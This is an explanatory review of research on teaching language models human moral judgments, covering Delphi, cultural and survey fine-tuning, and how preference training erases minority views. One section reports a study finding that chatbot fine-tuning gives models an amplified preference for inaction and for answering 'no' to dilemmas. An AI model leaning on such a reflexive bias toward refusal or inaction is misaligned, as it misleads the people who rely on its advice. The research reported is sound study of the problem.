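Delphi takes a short description of an act and produces a short verdict. Its verdict on killing a bear was "it's wrong". It judged that killing a bear to save a child was okay, but that killing one to please a child was wrong. Crowd workers accepted 92.8% of its answers to 1,000 new cases from the Norm Bank, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 and 60.2% for GPT-3.

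The comparison gives Delphi an advantage because it had trained on cases from the same collection. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples, closing about two thirds of the gap. Much of Delphi's lead may therefore have come from learning what kind of answer the test required.

With only 0.1% of the training examples, fewer than 2,000, Delphi already reached 86.9% accuracy. The full set raised this to 93.2%, so roughly a thousand times as much data added about six points. Making the examples more varied was a more efficient way to improve accuracy. Jiang and colleagues trained one version only on simple acts, such as "speaking", and another on a mixture that included acts in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The mixture gave 89.7% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for simple acts alone, even though it was one-seventh the size.

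Delphi did much worse on cases unlike those in the Norm Bank. On the psychologists' dilemmas that Nie and colleagues used, it chose the right answer out of three 22.6% of the time, little more than half as often as GPT-4. With a margin of error of 11 points, Delphi's true accuracy could be about the same as guessing, but it is still far below the 92.8% it scored on the Norm Bank.

The public found other failures within days. According to the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay and spending $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors to the website also got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and the Allen Institute for AI added a disclaimer.

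Jiang and colleagues later tested Delphi for one kind of bias, using statements that paired 38 human rights with 213 social groups, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements overall and about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the team changed "have" to "should have", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the rejections may therefore have reflected how the world treats poor people rather than a moral judgment about how it should.

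The team paid crowd workers to correct the answers to 78,131 questions that visitors had typed into the website, many of them about race, gender or religion. Adding the corrected answers to the training data cut the error rate from 1.3% to 0.7%.

Delphi's judgments about other cultures were only partly accurate. It correctly classed greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive.

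### The dispute over Delphi

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that better accuracy could not fix a system like Delphi, because at best it reproduces the views that the people who supplied its data held at the time. Those people were overwhelmingly white Americans, and many of the situations they judged came from r/AmITheAsshole.

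They also object that some of the data isn't about morality. For example, Delphi labeled drinking soy milk as bad for someone with a soy allergy, which is sound health advice, but drinking it isn't unethical.

Talat and colleagues' deeper objection is that Delphi prescribes norms, whatever its makers intend. Its makers presented it as a description of people's moral views, but a psychologist describing those views would report survey results, whereas Delphi answers users' questions by calling acts wrong. Talat and colleagues argue that such answers also treat the common view as the correct one. Prejudice against Roma people, for example, is common in much of Europe, and a model trained on moral verdicts from places where most people share it could learn it too. Talat and colleagues add that societies have corrected such views through argument, and that nobody can argue with a model about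 its reasons or hold it responsible.

In the 2025 journal version, Jiang and colleagues answer objections of this kind in general terms. They accept that Delphi represents a narrow group of Americans, say that they don't necessarily endorse its verdicts, and write that it isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions. They argue that learning from examples leaves researchers less room to impose their own values than writing rules would. In reply to the objection that moral disagreement makes the project hopeless, they say that research in law, anthropology and psychology has found important similarities between societies' moral systems.

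To address popular prejudice, the team draws on the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed looking for moral principles in the patterns of people's judgments about cases. He later held that principles of justice must also be able to overrule those judgments. The team built a version of Delphi that combines both ideas, adding rules based on ten moral principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". This version did 3.7% better than the original on a set of morally charged questions that Delphi had handled poorly, and 2% worse on the Norm Bank.

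This is a large concession to the critics, since it means accepting that agreement with the crowd is sometimes the wrong aim. It also gives researchers back the discretion that learning from examples was meant to reduce, because somebody has to choose the rules. Jiang and colleagues say they used Gert's principles as a demonstration, not an endorsement. The appeal to shared morality works for cases like helping a friend, but not for the case of the daughter who put her father in a care home, because people's verdicts on it differ.

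Delphi would be easier to defend against the charge that it tells people what is right or wrong if it gave replies such as "most American crowd workers would call this wrong." These would contain the same predictions as its current replies, but readers would be unlikely to mistake them for moral rulings.

### Learning how people divide

A model can also learn how people's verdicts split, which describes divisive cases more accurately than a single verdict does. Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters this way in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*. They used both parts of *Scruples*: the forum anecdotes and a set of 10,000 "dilemmas", in which crowd workers chose the less ethical of two unrelated actions.

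They compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two possible answers with people's answers. One of their measures was cross-entropy. For a single case it is

$$CE = -\left[h\log q + (1-h)\log(1-q)\right]$$

where $h$ is the share of people who give one of the answers and $q$ is the model's probability for that answer. Lower is better. A model that always puts 50% on each answer scores $\log 2$, or 0.693, however people divide.

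In one dilemma, people judged which of two actions was less ethical, posting amateur work on a piano forum or being angry with a boyfriend for not trusting the speaker about her whereabouts. Of those asked, 80% chose the anger. Before any fine-tuning, Zephyr gave that answer a probability of 2%, for a cross-entropy of about 3.2. GPT-4 gave it 99.8%, but its cross-entropy was still about 1.26, worse than the 0.693 of a coin flip, because it gave almost no probability to the answer chosen by the other 20%. The best possible score is 0.50, for a model that matched the split exactly.

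The other measure, Dirichlet-multinomial loss, scores how well a model predicts the whole set of votes on a case, allowing for uncertainty about the underlying split. Lower scores are again better. The table shows each score before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Cross-entropy, dilemmas | Cross-entropy, anecdotes | Dirichlet loss, dilemmas | Dirichlet loss, anecdotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 0.732 → 0.699 | 0.697 → 0.650 | 4.70 → 3.33 | 12.94 → 8.94 |
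| Mistral 7B | 0.709 → 0.700 | 0.670 → 0.665 | 4.51 → 3.21 | 12.50 → 8.54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.743 → 0.684 | 0.853 → 0.601 | 3.45 → 3.29 | 10.89 → 8.23 |

Every score improved, and the Dirichlet losses mostly fell by a quarter or more. But on the dilemmas, Zephyr and Mistral still had slightly worse cross-entropy after training than the coin flip, and Llama was only slightly better. Much of the improvement there probably came from making less confident predictions. Llama's result on the anecdotes is more encouraging, since 0.601 is well below the score for assigning equal probability to each answer.

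Senthilkumar and colleagues think the higher Dirichlet losses on anecdotes show that models struggle with complicated stories. A simpler explanation is that anecdotes in *Scruples* have more votes, about 19 on average, which is several times as many as dilemmas have. The more votes there are, the harder it is to predict them exactly.

They also report that the fine-tuned Mistral was on a par with GPT-4o. On the dilemmas, though, their results table gives Mistral a cross-entropy of 0.6999 and the text gives GPT-4o 0.6691. (The text has 0.6699 for Mistral, which looks like a misprint and may be where the claim came from.)

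Larger and more fluent models aren't necessarily better at predicting how people's judgments will divide. All three fine-tuned models had worse cross-entropy than BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that are a small fraction of their size. Lourie and colleagues had trained those two on the same data when they created *Scruples*. Senthilkumar and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possibility is that the older models learned to output the split in judgments directly, while the newer ones had to express it through their probabilities for the words "yes" and "no", which chatbot training had already pushed strongly toward one answer.

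### Verdicts from another culture

If a model mostly learns from verdicts the views of the people who gave them, verdicts from one country should help less in another. Jinnai (2024) tested this in *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?* with three Japanese models of 7 to 13 billion parameters.

He used the short commonsense cases from ETHICS, which people in the United States, Canada and Britain had written and judged, and JCommonsenseMorality, a Japanese dataset built the same way. To separate culture from language, he also machine-translated each set into the other language. He then trained each model on 14,000 cases from one of the four versions, using direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. The table shows the percentage of new Japanese cases on which each model then gave the recorded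 verdict.

| Training data | CALM2 | llm-jp | Swallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (three examples in the prompt) | 55.6 | 42.9 | 56.8 |
| Japanese verdicts, in Japanese | 78.4 | 75.8 | 78.1 |
| Japanese verdicts, in English | 67.7 | 70.3 | 76.3 |
| English speakers' verdicts, in Japanese | 49.1 | 63.2 | 75.5 |
| English speakers' verdicts, in English | 53.4 | 67.0 | 70.8 |

Training on Japanese verdicts worked best for every model. Even when translated into English, these verdicts worked better than English speakers' verdicts translated into Japanese. Jinnai concludes that cultural differences may be harder for models to overcome than language differences.

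The size of the cultural effect varies a lot between models, however. English speakers' verdicts in Japanese raised Swallow's accuracy by 18.7 points, compared with 21.3 points for Japanese speakers' verdicts, but they lowered CALM2's accuracy. All three models started near 50%, the level expected from guessing between two answers, so part of any gain may have come from learning to do the task at all. Training and test cases from the same dataset also share their writers' style and choice of subjects, as well as their culture. Jinnai notes that workers for the two datasets were also recruited through different websites.

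In the results on the English-language cases, an effect of language could easily be mistaken for an effect of culture. After training on Japanese verdicts in Japanese, CALM2's accuracy on ETHICS fell from 75.4% to 46.6%. When it was trained on the same verdicts translated into English, its accuracy was 76.7%, so the fall had to do with the language of the training data rather than the values in it.

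In a second experiment Jinnai trained CALM2 on ordinary chatbot data, with no moral verdicts. He translated real users' questions from English and had the model write two replies to each. A reward model, which is a model trained to predict people's ratings, then picked the better reply. About 40% of that reward model's own training data was in English, another 40% in Spanish, and only 0.4% in Japanese. Accuracy on the Japanese cases still rose from 55.6% to 72.1%, compared with 78.4% after training on Japanese verdicts. On ETHICS it fell from 75.4% to 61.2%, which Jinnai puts down to the model's English getting worse. (His conclusion mistakenly reports an improvement on both.)

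Training on foreign ratings can improve agreement with Japanese verdicts, perhaps just by making a weak model better at following instructions, but the model still doesn't match the verdict in some cases. For example, one Japanese case reads, in translation, "I'm addicted to gambling", and the recorded verdict is that this is wrong. The version of CALM2 trained on Japanese verdicts agreed, while the version trained on chatbot data answered that it couldn't tell without more information about the gambling.

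### Whose ratings train the model

Developers of commercial chatbots rely heavily on ratings of replies, so it matters who does the rating. Ali, Zhao and colleagues deliberately varied the raters in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026). They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five replies to gender-related prompts, written by an old chatbot without safety training, for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings in total.

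Raters of the same reply gave different scores about 85% of the time. Some of the differences were between groups. Men rated replies 18% less toxic than women did, conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These group differences come from a regression on ranked answers, so the percentages probably refer to the odds of giving a higher rating, not to distances on the five-point scale. People within each group also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group, where 1 means raters always agree and 0 means they agree no more than by chance.

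The team then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' replies. Training on women's ratings instead of men's made replies 3.5 percentage points less toxic. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points, and training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 4.6.

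GPT-4o-mini applied one idea of emotional awareness to every model, so this result doesn't show that white liberals make better raters. If Black participants have a somewhat different idea of emotional awareness, a model that had learned theirs perfectly could still get a lower score. Checking this would have required new Black participants to rate that model's replies. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but that doesn't settle the matter, because those experts may not share Black participants' idea of emotional awareness.

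How the team combined the ratings had a larger effect than whose ratings it used. Each row below shows one way of handling disagreement about toxicity and the resulting fall in toxicity compared with no fine-tuning.

| Method | Fall in toxicity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 24.2 |
| Average the ratings | 22.9 |
| Take the majority rating | 15.8 |
| Use one rater at random | 14.6 |
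| Keep only unanimous cases | 3.9 |

Ali and colleagues report that keeping every rating worked 53% better than majority voting, and they argue that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it also reduces each reply to a single number. Majority voting may mainly lose the strength of people's reactions. If two people find a reply slightly toxic and a third finds it extremely toxic, the third rating changes the average but not the majority rating. Using only unanimous cases could have done poorly simply because it discarded most of the data, whether or not lost perspectives mattered.

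Training on toxicity ratings alone cut toxicity by 24.3 points, but training on both toxicity and emotional awareness ratings cut it by only 15.9. Emotional awareness rose by 7 to 8 points whichever ratings the models trained on.

None of this measures moral agreement. A reply can be non-toxic and understanding and still tell the daughter that she did wrong when most people think she didn't. The experiment shows that raters' backgrounds affect a model's behavior, but not whether a more varied group of raters would bring the model's moral judgments closer to anyone's.

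### How averaging erases minority views

Recruiting more varied raters doesn't by itself produce a model that reflects them. Standard training assumes that each reply has a single quality score, or reward $r$, and that the chance of a rater preferring reply $A$ to reply $B$ depends on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the daughter asks whether she did wrong. Reply $A$ reassures her and reply $B$ tells her that she let her father down. If 60% of raters prefer $A$, the rewards that fit best differ by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Training would find the same difference if every rater leaned slightly towards $A$, so the rewards have already lost the information that four in ten people firmly prefer $B$.

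The next step makes the imbalance larger. Training pushes the model towards replies with higher rewards, while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps it close to the original model. The odds of the two replies end up as

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\,e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the trained one. If the original model gave the two replies equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, a common setting, the new odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. A 60–40 split among raters has become a model that reassures the daughter 98% of the time.

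In this calculation, the minority view nearly disappears even though every rater's vote counts equally. Adding people who hold that view changes little until they are nearly half of the raters, and once they pass half, the model heavily favors their view instead. Real training is more complicated, but the calculation is consistent with the earlier finding that models are much more one-sided than people on divisive cases.

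Talat and colleagues think that averaging moral judgments is a mistake in principle. They contrast it with a well-known contest in which the average of a crowd's guesses came very close to the weight of an ox. Averaging worked there because the ox had a true weight and people's errors cancelled out. They argue that moral disagreements, unlike those guesses, aren't errors about a fact that somebody could check. A moral realist, who believes there are moral facts, could dispute that, but would still need a reason to think that people's mistakes cancel out, because averaging doesn't remove prejudices that people share.

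One remedy is to train a model to predict each rater's answers separately instead of merging them. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work that did this and recovered minority views that a majority vote had removed. A developer could then see when a reply pleases most people but offends one group, though someone would still have to decide what to do about it.

### Projects that collect public input

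Four larger projects have gathered ratings or principles from a wider public, but they don't yet show whether broader participation improves moral agreement because they measured other things.

The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, has the broadest range of participants. It records 1,500 people from 75 countries rating the replies of 21 models in about 8,000 live conversations, many of them about values or controversial subjects. Each rating is linked to a profile of the rater, so researchers can see who disagreed with whom. However, the project did not train a model on the data and then test that model's moral judgments.

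Meta's Community Alignment dataset, released in 2025, contains almost 200,000 comparisons between replies, made by people in five countries. The researchers also surveyed 15,000 people and found that their preferences varied far more than the replies of 21 leading models. This limits what ratings can capture. If both replies reassure the daughter, a rater who thinks she failed her father can't express that view, and recruiting more raters who share it won't help. The researchers therefore generated replies that deliberately expressed different values. They tested which replies people preferred, but not whether a trained model's moral verdicts matched people's.

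In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic turned the most widely supported ones into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers during training. It compared the resulting model with one trained on principles written by its own staff. The public's model showed less social bias on a standard test and was about equally capable, and the two models expressed similar political opinions. Nobody tested whether the public's model agreed better with the public about moral cases, though the participants could have judged such cases themselves.

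For its August 2025 collective alignment study, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people worldwide to rank possible replies to contentious prompts. It compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and changed some passages where the two diverged. The study tested the document and did not report whether models trained on the revised text agreed more closely with the participants.

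All four projects could have value even if agreement never improved, because people may reasonably want a say in how widely used systems behave. But a fair process isn't evidence that varied data improves agreement. That evidence would have to come from a closer match between the models' judgments and people's.

### Biases that chatbot training can add

Training on ratings can also make a model's moral judgments less like people's. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people's answers to moral dilemmas with those of GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The first of its four studies used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Two more studies checked the results, one with reworded dilemmas and 474 participants, the other with everyday cases adapted from Reddit and 491 participants.

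The models showed two biases: omission bias, a preference for doing nothing that was stronger in the models than in people, and the bias towards answering "no" mentioned earlier. Researchers can tell the two apart by asking about the same choice in opposite ways. Suppose someone is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. A model that only prefers inaction will answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and "yes" when asked whether to stay on it. A model that answers "no" to both is reacting to the form of the question.

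According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, changing the wording in this way changed people's answers on the Reddit cases by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and the models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points. The preference for inaction also affected how kind the models appeared. When helping others meant doing something, such as quitting a job, the models chose to help about half the time, much as people did. When it meant carrying on as before, the models chose to help 99.25% of the time, while people still did so about half the time. A study that used only the second kind of question would have made the models look much kinder than people.

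In the fourth study, the team looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan reports that the version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases, while the pretrained version and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments, had neither. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that models simply pick up the biases from human writing, since the pretrained version was trained on the same text.

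The study is weaker evidence about which part of chatbot training is responsible, because that training combines example conversations, safety rules and ratings, and the study didn't separate them. It also covers only one family of models, from 2024. A pretrained model may look unbiased partly because its answers are erratic and so don't lean either way. Centaur's result is harder to explain this way, but a model can lack the two biases and still disagree with people. Centaur was one of the models whose answers largely failed to reflect the changes Schröder and colleagues made to a scenario's meaning.

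Results for older models loosely fit the same pattern. Nie and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5, one fine-tuned on example answers and a later one that also had reinforcement learning from human ratings. The later version agreed better with people about what caused an event (41% against 38%) but worse about what was morally permissible (20% against 32%). The moral figures have margins of error of 7 or 8 points, so the drop could be smaller than it looks. An early Claude model, also trained on human ratings, reached 37%, so such training doesn't always have this effect. Jinnai's Japanese model improved on moral cases after ordinary chatbot training.

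Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers behind the four studies, told Dolan that asking people how much they like a model's replies isn't enough to catch such biases. A rater normally sees the answer to only one version of a question, and either "No, stay on the call" or "No, don't stay on the call" can earn a good rating if it comes with sensible reasons. People can see the contradiction only when they compare the answers to both versions.

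## Training on values surveys and cultural texts

Most large collections of moral verdicts come from Americans or from English-language forums. The World Values Survey covers much more of the world, with answers from 93,728 people in 64 countries in its seventh wave (2017 to 2022). Several teams have fine-tuned models on such answers. This usually makes the models better at predicting survey answers, sometimes even for countries and questions not in the training data. But some of the gain comes from predicting the same answer for everyone in a group, and models that predict survey answers better may not agree more with people's judgments of moral cases.

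### From a survey answer to a training example

One of the survey's questions has respondents rate how important God is in their lives, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very). *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reports an average of 2.8 in China, where 52% of people chose 1, and 6.7 in the United States, where 39% chose 10. Researchers can make training examples from each person's answers or from each group's.

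Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, trained a model on individual people's answers to survey questions, including this one. A profile of about 60 words gives each respondent's age, sex, country and religion, how much they trust others, and how traditional their values are. The model learns to predict the number that person chose from the profile and the question. Of 100 typical Chinese examples, about 52 would have the answer 1 and the rest would have higher numbers, so the training data would reflect how much people in China disagree.

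Czolgowski and Iyasele used only each group's most common answer for training. The question about God illustrates the method, although they kept it out of training so that they could test models on it. If each country were one group, China would supply a single example with the answer 1, and the United States a single example with the answer 10. The data would omit the answers of the 61% of Americans who did not choose 10.

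A model that learned the American example perfectly would answer 10 every time. Czolgowski and Iyasele measure misalignment by Wasserstein distance divided by 9, the largest possible gap between two answers on this scale. When all of a model's answers are at one end of the scale, the distance is the gap between that end and the human average, so here it would be (10 − 6.7) / 9, or about 0.37. Bielik-11B, a Polish model they tested, had an average distance of 0.29 from American groups before any survey training. Learning the most common American answer could therefore move a model further from Americans as a whole.

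### An early experiment with GPT-2

In *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 model, on survey answers about topics such as divorce, abortion and political violence. They turned each participant's answer into a sentence, such as "A person in Mexico believes getting a divorce is never justifiable", and trained the model to predict the next word. They trained one version on the World Values Survey (55 countries, 19 topics) and another on a Pew survey (40 countries, eight topics).

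They then compared the model's scores with national average ratings left out of training. In different runs, they left out random combinations of country and topic, about a fifth of the countries, or about a fifth of the topics. The table gives the correlation before and after training.

| Left out of training | World Values Survey | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of country and topic | 0.27 → 0.83 | 0.20 → 0.82 |
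| Whole countries | 0.23 → 0.76 | 0.06 → 0.76 |
| Whole topics | 0.29 → 0.51 | −0.15 → 0.73 |

A model can again do well on unseen countries by repeating judgments that most countries share, so that result is less impressive than it looks. Unseen topics are a harder test, but only two of Pew's topics were left out of training, so the 0.73 depends heavily on whether the model put those two in the right order. The rise from 0.29 to 0.51 on four unseen topics from the World Values Survey is probably the best evidence that some of the learning carried over to new topics.

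Ramezani and Xu also checked whether the model had learned which topics countries disagree about. For each topic, they compared how much the model's scores varied between countries with how much people's ratings did. Survey training raised the correlation from 0.58 to 0.89, although in this run the model had seen every topic during training. So the training doesn't always remove differences between countries, and in this case it taught the model which topics countries disagree about.

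Training on the surveys reduced GPT-2's agreement with English speakers. Before this training, its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with English speakers' ratings of 100 short statements, many of them widely shared norms such as not killing people. The correlation fell to between 0.70 and 0.72 after training on the World Values Survey, and to between 0.61 and 0.67 after training on Pew. Ramezani and Xu describe this as a trade-off between knowledge of many cultures and knowledge of English speakers' norms. But training on any large set of near-identical sentences might have had a similar effect. A control model trained on unrelated sentences would have helped to separate the two explanations.

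### Adding descriptions of norms

Survey answers are abstract. A survey can show that most people in a country consider family very important without showing what they expect of a grown-up daughter. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore supplemented the survey data with Wikipedia articles about each culture and with NormAd, a collection of everyday situations that illustrate local norms, such as how to treat elders at a formal gathering.

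They worked with the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and trained a separate version of each for ten cultures, including Korean, Turkish and Arab culture. Every version then classified texts from all ten cultures as offensive or not. There were 68,607 texts, which people had already labelled. If training had made the versions culturally distinct, the Korean version should do best on Korean texts, the Turkish version on Turkish texts, and so on. Adilazuarda and colleagues measure this with

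$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{ii}}{\max_j M_{ji}}$$

where $n$ is the number of cultures and $M_{ji}$ is the F1 score that the version for culture $j$ gets on texts from culture $i$. The score is 1 if no version beats the local one on any culture's texts.

| Training data | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
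| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

In a study by Adilazuarda and colleagues, adding NormAd to the survey raised the distinctiveness score for all three models, but adding Wikipedia lowered it for Gemma and Qwen. Using all three sources never produced a higher score than the survey alone. They nonetheless write that the added texts consistently improve distinctiveness.

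The measure is also seriously flawed, because ten versions that gave identical answers would tie for best on every culture's texts and produce a perfect score of 1. Qwen's 0.92 could therefore mean that its versions suit their cultures well or that they barely differ. Llama's lower score of 0.76 is more informative. It means that versions for other cultures often did better than the local one, so survey training had not given Llama much cultural specialisation. It doesn't show that the survey reduced earlier differences, because a model without survey training has no separate versions to compare.

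The case for NormAd is strongest with Llama. The ranking of Llama's versions shifted towards the expected pattern, and its average F1 on the offensiveness task rose from 29.6 after training on the survey alone to 40.9 with NormAd added. Gemma's rose only from 39.2 to 40.0, and Qwen's fell slightly, from 48.1 to 47.7. Even Llama's gain is only indirect evidence about moral agreement, because the task tests whether a model can spot offensive language, not whether it can judge if an act is wrong.

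Adilazuarda and colleagues also report that survey training interferes with factual knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects such as biology and mathematics, Llama scored 45.4 before survey training and an average of 42.8 after it. The version of Llama without chat training fell from 35.1 to an average of 33.6, but its ten survey-trained versions ranged from 19.7 (Turkish) to 48.7 (Bengali). Survey answers are unlikely to have improved the model's knowledge of the tested subjects, so the scores must partly reflect how well each version handled the test's format. Gemma trained on NormAd alone scored 8.1, far below the 25 expected from guessing among four options, and Adilazuarda and colleagues suspect that it had become worse at following instructions. Llama trained on both the survey and NormAd scored 50.4, higher than before any training. The loss of knowledge may therefore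 be smaller than the lower scores suggest.

Models might also learn values from religious texts. *Six Llamas* (2026) describes copies of one model trained on the texts of five religious traditions. Such training could improve agreement with believers only to the extent that they base their judgments on those texts. For example, a model that had learned Catholic teaching would condemn contraception, which many Catholics accept. To measure agreement, researchers need the judgments of living adherents, including those who disagree with official teaching.

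### Better predictions with less variety

Ziaei asked whether models that predict survey answers more accurately also reproduce the disagreement among the people surveyed. The test covered 12 countries and 10,000 pairings of a respondent with a question. For each pairing, the model read the respondent's profile and predicted their answer. The six questions, which were not used in training, were about the importance of family, whether men make better political leaders, confidence in religious institutions, confidence in the government, whether homosexuality can be justified, and whether wife-beating can be justified.

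Ziaei measured variety by dividing the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of people's answers for each country and question. A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers are as spread out as people's, and 0 means that the model gives the same answer for everyone in the country.

Ziaei made the most useful comparison by testing one model at each published stage of its training. The model was Tulu 3, a chatbot that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1 70B in 2024. Ziaei then fine-tuned one of these stages on 100,000 survey answers. "Western" here means Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. The other countries are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

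| Stage | Exact answers | Wasserstein distance | Spread ratio, Western | Spread ratio, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama 3.1 70B | 50.3% | 0.52 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After training on example conversations | 51.2% | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After survey training | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Most of the variety disappeared before the model was trained on any survey data. Training on example conversations cut the overall spread ratio from 1.22 to 0.59, added less than a point of accuracy, and created a gap between Western and other countries. Survey training then raised accuracy by 8.2 points and reduced variety further.

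Survey training also lowered the Wasserstein distance from 0.69 to 0.55, so the model's answers moved closer to people's overall. They were less varied than before but nearer the right part of the scale. The pretrained model did about as well on this measure without any survey training. Its high spread ratio is not evidence that it understood people's differences, because a model that answered at random could also have one.

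The accuracy figures are modest too. Always giving the most common answer to each question would be right 52.6% of the time, which is about as good as GPT-4o's 52.8%. Giving each country's most common answer would be right 63.2% of the time, so a short lookup table would beat the best model in the study. (The table has an advantage, since Ziaei compiled it from the test answers themselves.)

Variety fell most in African countries. After survey training, the spread ratio was 0.87 for Britain, 0.25 for Kenya, 0.16 for Ethiopia and 0.11 for Nigeria. But Qwen 3.5 9B, a much smaller model, kept about the same share of the spread in both groups of countries.

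The ratio measures disagreement within countries, whereas Ziaei's subtitle refers to erasing "cross-cultural variance". A model could lose the variety within each country but keep a difference between them, for example by giving one answer for all Nigerians and another for all Germans. The clearest evidence that differences between countries disappeared comes from the question about wife-beating. The survey-trained Tulu answered 1, "never justifiable", for all 1,544 respondents, while the average human answer was 3.44 in Kenya, 2.23 in Nigeria and 2.31 in Bangladesh. GPT-4o also answered 1 for everyone, without any survey training, so the survey data may not be the cause.

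The task was to predict what each respondent had said, so a model that won't say wife-beating can be justified will be wrong about the respondents who said it can, even if many people would be glad of its refusal. A charity planning a campaign against domestic violence in Kenya would be badly misled by a forecast that everyone there already opposes it.

### Why a higher score can mean less variety

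Exact-match accuracy rewards a model for ignoring disagreement among respondents. On the duty to care for parents, a model that always answered "agree" would match 60% of Mongolian respondents, while one that chose randomly among the three answers in the same proportions as respondents did would match only about 44%.

Profiles help only if they explain why people differ. If $Y$ is a person's answer and $X$ is their profile, the variation in answers has two parts:

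$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]) + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)]$$

The first term is the variation between the average answers of different profiles, and the second is the variation among people who share a profile, such as traditional, trusting Orthodox men of 40 from Ethiopia. A model that gives each profile its average answer keeps only the first term. Ziaei estimated from the full survey data that such a model would have a spread ratio of about 0.31, even if its averages were exact. The ratio compares standard deviations, so profiles explain only about a tenth of the variance, and the rest is disagreement among people with the same profile.

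By this standard, the survey-trained Tulu's overall ratio of 0.50 is not especially low. Its ratios for Western countries are about twice what the profiles would support, so the model may be exaggerating the differences between Western respondents. Its ratios for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya are below that level, and Ziaei concludes that the model missed differences that could be inferred from the profiles. This is plausible but not certain, because the model gave the most likely answer for each profile, not the average one. On a question like the one on wife-beating, where 1 may be the most common answer for nearly every profile, the most accurate model's answers might not vary at all.

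Ziaei partly attributes the loss to cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in fine-tuning, arguing that it pushes a model towards each profile's average answer. Squared error has that effect, but cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match how people's answers are divided, so fine-tuning on individual answers shouldn't by itself remove disagreement. In Ziaei's results, ordinary fine-tuning on respondents' answers raised Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy from 38.4% to 52.9% and lowered its spread ratio only from 0.73 to 0.68.

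Direct preference optimisation, which Ziaei used for Tulu, is a more likely cause. Each training pair ranked a respondent's own answer above a different answer given by someone else. Like training on ratings, this can turn a 60–40 split into near-certainty. Ziaei used a weak penalty (0.05) for moving away from the original model, so in theory the odds would reach about 3,300 to 1, though real training stops well short of that.

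The survey-trained Tulu usually gave one answer a very high probability. When Ziaei sampled its answers from these probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one, only 3.7% of its predictions changed and the spread ratio barely moved. In a separate experiment, Ziaei used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen for each answer in proportion to how many people in the country had given it. This reward is highest when the model always gives the most popular answer, not when its answers match the population's, and the spread ratio fell to 0.21.

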